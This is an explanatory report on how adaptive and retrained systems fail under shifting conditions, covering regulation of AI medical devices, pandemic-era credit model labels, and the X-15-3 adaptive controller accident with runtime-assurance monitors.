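The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices much. Others may find it hard to specify changes and tests years ahead, or may prefer to wait and cover several improvements in one new submission. The 5.4% figure alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

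### Monitoring devices in use

A plan is most useful if the manufacturer notices when its device needs a change. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because the decline is not itself a reportable event. If the intensive care alarm's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 200 of every 1,000 cases instead of 100. Each extra miss would look like the ones staff had always seen, so only a count across many patients would reveal the change.

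The FDA listed pilot projects on real-world monitoring in its 2021 action plan. Its 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due in December.

In the law that funded the FDA for 2026, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's guidance priorities for 2026, but describes them as still to come. For now, how a device is monitored depends largely on what its manufacturer has proposed and the FDA has accepted.

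### The European Union's rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops from biased outputs, and to take measures against any that remain. The FDA's guidance has no equivalent rule, although its questions about bias in new training data partly address the same problem.

Article 15 fits some feedback loops better than others. If a biased model keeps selecting the same group for checks, as in the Dutch benefits case, its outputs clearly distort its future training data. A good hospital alarm can produce correct outputs, but the successful treatment that follows still distorts the data. It is unclear whether regulators will treat that as "biased outputs".

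Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. As with the American plans, changes are exempt if the developer defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two problems with the exception. The Act does not specify how much detail the developer must give about future changes. Its concept of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to assess the same update in two different ways. The article describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model from outside the EU.

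An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in medical devices and other products covered by separate EU safety laws.

### Changes nobody foresaw

The main objection to planning changes in advance is that a manufacturer can include only the changes it foresees, and shocks are unforeseen. *AEGIS* criticizes current frameworks more broadly for providing no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifts.

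The best reply is that a plan has to describe the repair, not the event that makes it necessary. "Retrain on newer data from the same sensors when performance falls" could cover a new virus, a new drug or a change in hospital routine, even if nobody had imagined any of them. But this works only if the repair stays within the plan. Suppose an epidemic changes the patients whom the intensive care alarm monitors:

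| Effect of the epidemic | Repair | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs appear in new combinations | Retrain on the same signals | Yes, if the new version passes its test |
| An unmonitored sign becomes important | Add a new kind of sensor | No, unless the plan already includes it |
| Instability becomes harder to detect | Retrain and accept lower sensitivity | It depends on the wording of the test |

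In the last case, suppose the original alarm caught 90% of cases before the epidemic but now catches only 75%, while a retrained version catches 84%. If the plan requires at least 87%, the retrained version fails, and hospitals have to keep using the worse original. If the plan instead requires comparing both versions on the same current patients, the retrained version passes because it is nine points better. The FDA's example describes the margin both relative to the original device and relative to its baseline sensitivity. Before a shock, the two tests give similar results, so a manufacturer could easily overlook the difference when writing the plan.

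A plan for retraining would probably also be too slow to help during the first wave of an epidemic. If the participating hospitals record 20 cases of instability a day, collecting 1,000 new test cases takes 50 days, not counting the analysis. Michigan's hospital paused the Epic Sepsis Model within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission.

A manufacturer can prepare for that period with a fallback. For example, the alarm could switch to fixed limits on heart rate and blood oxygen whenever its inputs move outside the range on which the manufacturer tested the model. The fixed limits might cause more false alarms, and they would not help if the sensors were faulty. But if the manufacturer builds the fallback into the original device, the FDA can review it before release, and switching to it during a shock does not count as a modification.

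## Credit models when the pandemic hid defaults

A lender usually waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower will repay. In 2020, many of the repayment records American lenders received were also misleading. Unemployment rose more in one month than in any other since records began in 1948, yet credit records showed fewer people falling behind on their debts. This was partly because a law required lenders to report many loans as "current" even if the borrowers had stopped paying.

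The credit scoring formulas in this case did not update automatically during use. Most of the figures below use Equifax Risk Score 3.0, a fixed formula whose inputs changed during the pandemic. Lenders' own models also generally stay fixed until staff refit them. The danger was that a routine refit on data from the relief period would lead a model to underestimate borrowers' risk.

### From past repayment to a default estimate

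To build a credit model, a lender takes its borrowers as they were on some past date and checks which of them fell at least 90 days behind during the next year. It then fits a formula that estimates the chance of that outcome from what it knew on that date. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists payment history, loan balances and the share of available credit in use as the main inputs to credit scores.

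Suppose that at a score of 580, ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that each extra 40 points doubles those odds. The estimated probability of default is then 1/11, or 9.1%, at 580 and 1/41, or 2.4%, at 660. The lender uses it to calculate

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed.

On a $10,000 loan where a default costs the bank 60% of the debt, the expected loss is $545 at a score of 580 and $146 at 660. The bank uses these estimates to help decide who gets a loan, what interest rate to charge, and how much money to set aside for losses.

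Staff monitor the model by comparing its estimates with actual defaults. If it predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 450 occurred, the estimates were too low overall, though the model may still have ranked borrowers correctly. Staff can recalibrate it by raising everyone's odds of default by about half. An estimate of 3% becomes 4.5%, and one of 10% becomes 14.5%. If the ranking is also wrong, they need to retrain the model or build a new one. All of these repairs depend on accurate records of who defaulted.

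### Rising unemployment and falling delinquency

Beach (2020) reported in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* that American unemployment rose 10.3 percentage points in April 2020, to 14.7%. This figure was probably too low, because interviewers had recorded many workers as employed but absent. If the survey had counted them as laid off, the rate would have been almost five percentage points higher before seasonal adjustment. A credit model that used unemployment as an input would therefore have received a faulty number during the shock.

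Credit records moved the other way. The figures below, from the New York Fed's *Total Household Debt Increased in Q4 2020* (2021), show the annualised share of debt that became seriously delinquent (at least 90 days late).

| Type of debt | Late 2019 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 1.10% | 0.65% |
| Student loans | 9.21% | 2.76% |
| Car loans | 2.36% | 1.84% |
| Credit cards | 5.32% | 4.12% |
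| All household debt | 2.36% | 1.25% |

The CARES Act of March 2020 let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year, an arrangement called forbearance. The government automatically paused payments on the student loans it held. Lenders had to keep reporting a paused loan as current if it had been current when the pause began. They also appear to have reported some already delinquent loans as current.

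Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021), in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, recovered part of the missing signal by measuring the share of borrowers who were either delinquent or in forbearance. For mortgages and car loans, this share closely followed unemployment.

The same law also gave many households enough money to keep paying. Most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned, whereas benefits replace about 40% of earnings in a typical recession. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson compared counties and found that where income support was one standard deviation more generous, the combined share was about two percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a quarter. They caution that this is a correlation and that other factors may explain it.

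Income support changed the real relation between losing a job and defaulting, so it caused drift, though the drift would last only as long as the payments did. The reporting rule worked like data corruption, because it changed what the records showed about unpaid loans but not the borrowers' finances.

Federal Reserve researchers disagree about how much forbearance raised credit scores. Goodman and colleagues consider it the main cause, while the Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (2021) describes an analysis that found relatively few households using the CARES Act programmes. Figures in Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post by New York Fed economists, suggest both may be partly right. About 13% of mortgage borrowers were in forbearance for at least a month in the first year, and their scores rose by 14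 points on average, compared with 7 for the rest. Averaged across all mortgage borrowers, the extra 7 points account for only about 0.9 of a 7.9-point rise, although paused student loans may have raised scores in both groups.

The effect was much larger for low scores, where it is most likely to change a lender's decision. Mortgage borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) gained 57 points on average. On the scale above, that gain would raise a borrower's score from 580 to 637 and cut the estimated probability of default from 9.1% to 3.6%.

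### What a retrained model would learn

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 borrowers. Normally, 2% of the employed ones and 20% of the unemployed ones default within a year. A recession leaves 1,500 of the borrowers unemployed. Income support halves the share of unemployed borrowers who stop paying, and forbearance then hides 60% of the missed payments among employed borrowers and 80% among unemployed ones.

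| | 8,500 employed | 1,500 unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults at the old rates | 170 (2%) | 300 (20%) |
| Borrowers who stop paying | 170 (2%) | 150 (10%) |
| Defaults in the records | 68 (0.8%) | 30 (2%) |

The old model predicts 470 defaults and the records show 98, so ordinary monitoring would make the model look far too pessimistic. A model retrained on these records would estimate the default risk at 0.8% for the employed and 2% for the unemployed. If relief then ends while 1,000 borrowers are still out of work, and the old default rates return, 380 borrowers in total will default, but the retrained model will predict 92.

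Recalibrating at that point would correct the predicted total of defaults but still understate the gap between the two groups. Multiplying every estimate by about four gives 3.3% for employed borrowers and 8.3% for unemployed ones, when the true rates are 2% and 20%. The bank would overcharge employed borrowers and undercharge unemployed ones until it had recorded enough new defaults to retrain the model again.

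Labeling everyone who stopped paying as a default would have helped, since that gives 320, far closer to the truth than 98. A lender can see missed payments on its own loans even when it has to report those loans as current, but it relies on credit reports for a borrower's debts to other lenders. Labeling every paused loan as a default would overcount defaults, because some people in forbearance kept paying. In March 2021 nearly 30% of mortgage borrowers in forbearance were still paying, and the share had been higher throughout 2020.

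### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. According to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), 26 banks took part, 17 of them British, and together they held about 88% of British bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said their models' performance had suffered.

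The survey did not measure how much accuracy the models had lost, and it covered every use of machine learning, including fraud checks and customer service. It also came too early for many banks to know much about how their credit models were doing, because a borrower who first missed a payment in April would not have been 90 days late until July.

In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) attribute the damage to large movements in variables such as unemployment and mortgage forbearance, and say that traditional models needed recalibrating too. Even so, half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important.

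Britain's relief programme also produced repayment labels for firms that banks' models might have turned down. The government fully guaranteed its Bounce Back Loans to businesses, and lenders made them without assessing creditworthiness. A bank that explores gets similar labels by approving a random share of doubtful cases. But the Bounce Back borrowers were not chosen at random, and some may have repaid differently because of the guarantee, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary loans.

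### How lenders overrode their models

Many banks responded with overlays, which are human adjustments to a model's output. In the example, a credit committee could raise the retrained model's estimate for unemployed borrowers from 2% to 15% in an afternoon, whereas new labels would take a year. But the 15% would rest on the committee's judgement, and the bank would need to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to remove the overlay.

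Lenders can also leave the relief period out of the training data. Excluding 18 months from a five-year record removes 30% of it, and the older records that remain may not reflect how people now borrow. Exclusion corrects only the labels, which are the repayment outcomes used to train the model. If forbearance gave a borrower a clean payment history in 2020, that history is still an input when she applies for a loan in 2022, and the model will rate her too highly. The lender could discount recent improvements in scores, but this would underrate some borrowers who really had paid down their debts.

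Stress scenarios avoid relying on a single forecast. A bank might estimate its losses at three levels of unemployment and weight each by its probability:

| Unemployment | Probability | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30% | $200 million |
| 9% | 50% | $350 million |
| 14% | 20% | $700 million |

The weighted average is $375 million. The losses in such a table are estimated from the past relation between unemployment and default, but income support changed that relation in 2020. A bank could run the scenarios with and without government support, but then it had to guess what Congress would do.

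Lenders do not seem to have fully trusted the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that borrowing stayed fairly flat among the people whose scores had risen most. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, the share of applicants who obtained new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. Banks also reported tighter lending standards on balance. Applications also fell, so weaker demand explains part of the flat borrowing. It does not explain why a smaller share of applicants succeeded.

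### Losses that did not arrive, and some that came later

In May 2021, New York Fed economists estimated what might happen when mortgage forbearance ended. About 2.9% of mortgage borrowers were in forbearance and making no payments. If all of them became seriously delinquent, the serious delinquency rate would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%, well above the 1.3% before the pandemic. The economists called this a conservative way of thinking about the risk and did not expect all of those borrowers to fall behind.

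The predicted wave of delinquencies had not come by autumn 2021. The New York Fed (2021) reported that 2.7% of all household debt was delinquent in late September, when forbearance was no longer widely available, two percentage points less than at the end of 2019. The share of mortgages newly becoming delinquent had risen only slightly from a record low, to 0.41%. These figures do not measure the same thing as the forecast, but a jump in serious mortgage delinquency to 3.8% would probably have shown up in them. Rising house prices had helped, because owners who could not pay were often able to sell.

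American banks set aside large reserves in early 2020 and released much of that money in 2021. With hindsight, the human adjustments and pessimistic scenarios were too cautious, and some people who would have repaid probably could not get a loan. That does not make them bad decisions, because one good outcome cannot show whether the probabilities behind them were wrong. In the table of scenarios, the bank's reserve is based on an average that includes a 20% chance of a $700 million loss, so the bank holds more than it needs 80% of the time.

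Credit card loans performed worse later. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card*, followed people whose scores had recently risen from below 600 to above it. Before the pandemic, this group's card delinquency rate moved similarly to everyone else's. After the surge in scores, the gap between the two rates widened and stayed wide. Sánchez and Mori call this suggestive evidence that people whose scores rose during the pandemic were less financially stable than those whose scores rose earlier. Rising prices and interest rates may also have hit this group harder.

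The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* (2025) cites a study which found that, among card accounts that became delinquent, those opened from 2021 to 2023 did so faster than those opened in 2019. The study attributes this to banks issuing cards to riskier customers. Lenders' caution of 2020 therefore seems to have faded while some credit scores were still inflated. Delinquency on cards from large banks was improving by the third quarter of 2025, according to Veksler and Sloan (2026) in *Q3 2025 Insights Report*.

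#### Student loans

The risk in student loans stayed hidden the longest. When the government marked delinquent loans as current in 2020, the median credit score of borrowers who had been behind, but not in default, rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Payments resumed in autumn 2023, but the government kept missed payments off credit reports for another year. During that year it also reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late, so some delinquency labels were permanently lost.

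Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) combines credit reports with government loan data to estimate the hidden delinquency rate. At the end of 2024, 15.6% of student debt was at least 30 days late, slightly more than before the pandemic, and 9.7 million people owed it. When reporting resumed in early 2025, the recorded delinquency rate rose from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquencies surge, sending credit scores plunging for borrowers*.

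The post also estimates, from pre-pandemic data, that a new serious delinquency on a student loan lowers a credit score by an average of 87 points for borrowers below 620 and 171 points for those at 760 or above. A lender that watched only credit reports would have seen almost no problem until early 2025, although the government's data had shown one earlier.

### What American supervisors now expect

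On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on bank models that had applied since 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

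SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so it probably would not cover order-routing software like Knight Capital's. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Banks have to rely on their own risk management for those.

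Under the guidance, sound validation means assessing whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring whether it still works as products, customers, data and markets change. The rigour of validation should match how much the bank depends on the model. Independent experts should have enough standing to force changes. If a model deteriorates, the bank may recalibrate it, rebuild it or apply an overlay. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

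In 2020, comparing output with recorded outcomes would have misled banks. Following SR 26-2's instruction to consider whether data are still relevant could have revealed the problem, but the guidance gives no test for deciding when labels have stopped being reliable. Its advice on models that rely heavily on expert judgement is more useful, as it recommends checking their results against outcomes. A bank could treat overlays the same way by recording each one with its reason and later calculating whether the adjusted estimate was closer to the outcome than the original.

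In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and promised that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request was still only planned on 9 July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of these concerns themselves.

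### Models that recalibrate themselves

SR 26-2 has no separate passage on models that recalibrate automatically. It treats recalibration as a step a bank considers after finding a problem, and says that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. The Bank of England went further, concluding after its survey that changes in performance like those of 2020 require more continuous monitoring and validation than static tests provide.

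The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises lenders, has applied its own principles for bank models since May 2024. They cover banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. Under them, the regulator also expects independent review of human adjustments to model output, which SR 26-2 mentions only briefly.

Many small automatic recalibrations can add up to a new model. Suppose a bank lets its model lower default estimates by up to 5% a month without human approval. After a year of relief-period data, the estimates could be 46% lower without exceeding the limit in any month. The bank would therefore also need a limit on the total change since the last full validation. For the same reason, the FDA has manufacturers compare each update of a medical device with the original.

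### When many lenders correct at once

Even if every bank validated its models well, the banks could all make the same mistake. Bholat and colleagues warn that if several banks use the same supplier and model, they may start to move as a herd, which could threaten the financial system. Their survey found that smaller banks were using outside suppliers more because of the pandemic.

A simple calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose ten equally large banks each misjudge default risk by a typical 20%, too high or too low. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error for the whole market is

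20% × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/10).

When banks' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the market's error is about 6%, because banks that lend too much partly offset those that lend too little. When *r* is 0.8, the market's error is about 18%, almost as large as a single bank's. Banks can still share an error even if they train different models, because they may use the same credit reports, and in 2020 one law changed those reports for every lender in the country.

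A correction that many banks make at once can also cause defaults that seem to confirm it. If all ten banks raise their default estimates together and cut lending, some borrowers who would have refinanced will default instead. The banks will then retrain their models on data with more defaults, and may cut lending again. The housing crash after 2007 worked in a similar way, as foreclosures pushed down house prices and lower prices led to more foreclosures. That crash is evidence that such a spiral can happen in credit markets, but not that retrained models have caused one.

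Under SR 26-2, each bank should consider the combined risk from its own models, including the data and assumptions they share. But a bank cannot know how many of its competitors are about to make the same correction. A supervisor could find out by having every large bank run its models on the same file of hypothetical borrowers before and after each retraining, and comparing how much their estimates change.

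## Military aircraft with controllers that adapt

An adaptive flight controller has to correct its errors within seconds, whereas banks had months in 2020 to decide how far to override their credit models. If the controller fails, the aircraft can break up before anyone steps in. The X-15-3, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, broke up this way on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

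### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The X-15-3's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly a controller reacts to an unwanted movement. If the nose pitches up at 2 degrees per second when the pilot has asked for no movement, a controller with a gain of 0.5 moves the tail surfaces 1 degree to oppose it.

The right gain depends on air density. Near the edge of space, moving the tail has almost no effect, so the gain should be high. In dense air, the same movement has a strong effect, and a high gain makes the aircraft oscillate. The tail surfaces take time to move, so an overly strong correction is still pushing after the nose has stopped, and the next correction has to be larger. Suppose oscillation begins when the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness exceeds 10. The gain can be as high as 1 when effectiveness is 10, but must fall to 0.2 if effectiveness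 rises to 50 as the aircraft descends.

Engineers can measure the air pressure and look up a suitable gain in a table. The MH-96 did not need to know the pressure. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it worked in a continuous loop:

1. It calculated an ideal response to the pilot's command. In pitch, the aircraft was to reach about 63% of the commanded rate of rotation after half a second.
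2. It compared this with the actual rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
3. It raised the gain until the control signals began to tremble at a known frequency, a sign that the system was on the verge of instability.
4. It lowered the gain when the trembling exceeded a preset size and raised it again when the trembling faded.

The trembling served as a label and arrived almost immediately. But it showed only whether the gain was too high at that moment, and only if the electronics could detect it.

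### Why pilots liked it

The MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains, flew 65 times on the X-15-3 from December 1961. The other two X-15s had fixed gains, and pilots rated all three aircraft about equally in most phases of flight. The MH-96 was better in thin air. On re-entry, its high gain damped out most of the aircraft's swaying before the air thickened. With fixed gains, the swaying often lasted until the forces on the aircraft were rising quickly, when a badly timed correction from the pilot could make it worse. NASA therefore used the X-15-3 for every flight planned above 270,000 feet, according to *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle*, NASA's 2000 history of the programme.

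The controller also compensated for changes that its designers had not measured precisely. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

This tolerance also hid changes that pilots wanted to notice. Lowering the landing gear normally tips the nose, a cue that the gear has moved. The MH-96 cancelled the movement, and some pilots missed the cue. Pilots also generally failed to notice when an electronic component broke, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. X-15 pilot Milt Thompson at first found it "somewhat unnerving" to command a computer instead of the aircraft.

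The gain was often above or below its ideal value, usually without consequence. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, and the fault that caused this was still present on the last flight.

### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 drops from its carrier aircraft |
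| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports that computer and instrument malfunction lights are on |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the thrusters |
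| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a steep inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

When the spin ended at 118,000 feet, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing, according to NASA. The aircraft was diving at 160,000 feet a minute. Air is normally more than ten times denser at 65,000 feet, where the aircraft broke up, than at 118,000 feet, so the controller's gain had to come down quickly.

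#### Why the gain stayed too high

NASA's 1971 report describes several weaknesses that together explain the controller's failure. The first was slack in the mechanical linkages. The slack absorbed small tremors before they reached the control surfaces, so the controller could not detect that it had passed the edge of instability. On re-entries the gain therefore tended to stay at its maximum while the safe limit fell. Once a larger movement took up the slack, the controller reacted far too strongly.

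The second was the speed of the control surfaces, which could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. Swinging a surface 5 degrees each way once a second requires a peak speed of about 31 degrees per second, so the surface falls behind its commands. A late correction can push the nose in the direction it is already going, which keeps the oscillation going. Engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation of roughly constant size a limit cycle.

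The third weakness was in the error signal. During the two earlier losses of control, large, slow signals had overloaded the electronics and masked the fast trembling that the gain changer was built to detect as a sign of excessive gain. Because the gain changer detected no trembling, it raised the gain further. The error signal was therefore missing when the gain was furthest above its limit.

The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. When the pitch oscillation took up all their movement, the pilot had no roll control left to turn the aircraft upright. NASA reports that this happened after the spin on the final flight. The forces reached 15 times gravity before the aircraft broke up.

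#### Pilot, controller or ground crew?

The 1968 accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It found that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. Controllers on the ground could not see the aircraft's heading, and one told Adams he was in "real good shape" half a minute before he reported the spin. The board recommended that the control room get a heading display and that doctors screen pilots for vertigo.

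Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault. Managers had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment that they did not consider critical to flight. The fault left Adams without reliable control. The ground crew knew about the malfunction lights but did not abort the mission. Barshi's team found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

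They also think that Adams forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. William Dana, who made the X-15's last flight, similarly thought the aircraft might have survived with fixed gains. A fallback therefore existed, but a pilot with an extreme workload had to activate it. According to the abstract of *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the accelerations eventually incapacitated Adams.

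### What a proof of stability requires

The MH-96 was designed without a mathematical proof that its adjustments would keep the aircraft under control. Later theory requires such a proof, usually based on a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer looks for a quantity *V*, similar to energy, that is zero only when the system is behaving exactly as intended, and shows that *V* never increases.

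A system with one error, *x*, is enough to show the method. Left alone, the error grows at a rate of 2*x*. The controller pushes back with gain *k*, so the error changes at a rate of (2 − *k*)*x* and shrinks only if *k* is above 2. The controller doesn't know the number 2. It simply raises *k* at a rate of *x*², quickly when the error is large and slowly when it is small. Now take

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − 3)²/2.

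The rate of change of *V* is *x*²(2 − *k*) + *x*²(*k* − 3) = −*x*². *V* therefore falls whenever there is an error, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. If the error starts at 1 and the gain at 0, *V* starts at 5, and the error can never exceed √10, or about 3.2.

The proof does not show whether an aircraft would survive an error of 3.2. A limit cycle also stays within bounds, and one destroyed the X-15-3. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, a photo caption, quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The example above is not robust either, because sensor noise would stop *x* from settling at exactly zero. Since *x*² is never negative, the gain would rise slowly for as long as the system ran.

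Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, designed a replacement for the MH-96 along these lines. An earlier conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, sets out the equations. The new controller starts from conventional gains calculated for ten points along the flight path and adds an adaptive correction. When the adaptive parameters reach a preset bound, an extra term pulls them back, which deals with the creeping gain. The proof needs some further conditions:

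- The designer knows how far each control surface can move. The controller can then subtract the error that arises because a surface has reached its stop, and adapt only to the rest.
- The designer knows in which direction each surface pushes the aircraft, even if a fault has weakened its effect.
- The behaviour that the controller tries to reproduce is itself stable.
- The commands change slowly enough, a condition that Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, attach to the underlying result.

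Dydek and colleagues tested both controllers in a simulation in which the right tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and dived, much as the real one had. With the new controller, it completed the flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller design.

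That claim goes too far. The researchers assumed that the electrical fault caused the 80% loss, and they chose that figure because its effects resembled the accident. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams's did, and the oscillation that destroyed it began afterward. The conference paper's equations also limit how far the control surfaces can move but not how fast, although the limit of 26 degrees per second was central to the real failure. The simulation is good evidence that the new controller handles one severe fault that the old one could not.

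Work on adaptive control continued after the accident. An adaptive system that NASA planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### Switching to a simpler controller in time

A proof becomes harder to obtain as the controller becomes more complicated, and may not be obtainable for a large neural network. Engineers therefore use an approach called runtime assurance. The complicated controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still recover from the current situation. The monitor switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft.

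The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In one of his examples, a slow sorting program that is simple enough to prove correct backs up a fast one that may contain bugs. If a check finds that the fast program's list is out of order, the slow program sorts it again.

An aircraft cannot start again after a bad command, so for physical systems Sha's monitor uses a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system back without breaking any limit on the way. Lyapunov's method helps to find this region using a function *V* of the system's state. If *V* never rises under the simple controller, and every state with *V* below 5 is safe, then a system handed over to that controller when *V* is 4.9 will stay safe. The complicated controller can issue any command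 while the system stays inside the region, and nobody has to prove anything about that controller. Sha's practical example of the two-controller idea is the Boeing 777, whose backup control software is based on that of the older 747.

#### A braking example

Take a self-driving vehicle that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and needs

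20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

A monitor that switched only when the wall was 40 metres away would switch too late. Suppose that 0.4 seconds can pass between one check and the time the brakes take effect after the next check, and that in the worst case the untrusted controller accelerates the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared throughout. The vehicle covers 8.2 metres and reaches 21.2 metres per second, and it then needs another 44.9 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the wall is just over 53 metres away.

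| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 m | 17 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 53 m |
| 30 | 90 m | 110 m |

If the monitor switches too early, it takes over when nothing is wrong, and the operator loses the benefit of the better controller. If its assumptions are wrong, the guarantee fails. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle in the example would hit the wall at about 16 metres per second, even though the monitor worked as designed.

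Runtime assurance might have helped the X-15-3. A monitor could have switched to fixed gains once the control surfaces had been moving at their maximum speed for, say, a second. It would have had 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up. Preventing the spin would have been harder, because a monitor needs reliable measurements and the computer that processed the aircraft's flight data had malfunctioned.

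### Ground-collision avoidance and the X-62A

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which does not learn, continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at once, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

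An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 180 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at five times gravity, it needs roughly 650 metres of height, plus a safety margin. Pilots often fly low on purpose and would turn off a ground-avoidance system if it kept interrupting them, so the designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

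By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them had passed out during hard turns, so a warning would not have helped. The record is impressive for such a simple rule, but it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

The Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test flight control by machine learning. Software agents trained in simulators first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, it disconnects the experimental software and returns to its ordinary controls. Two safety pilots on board can also take over, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

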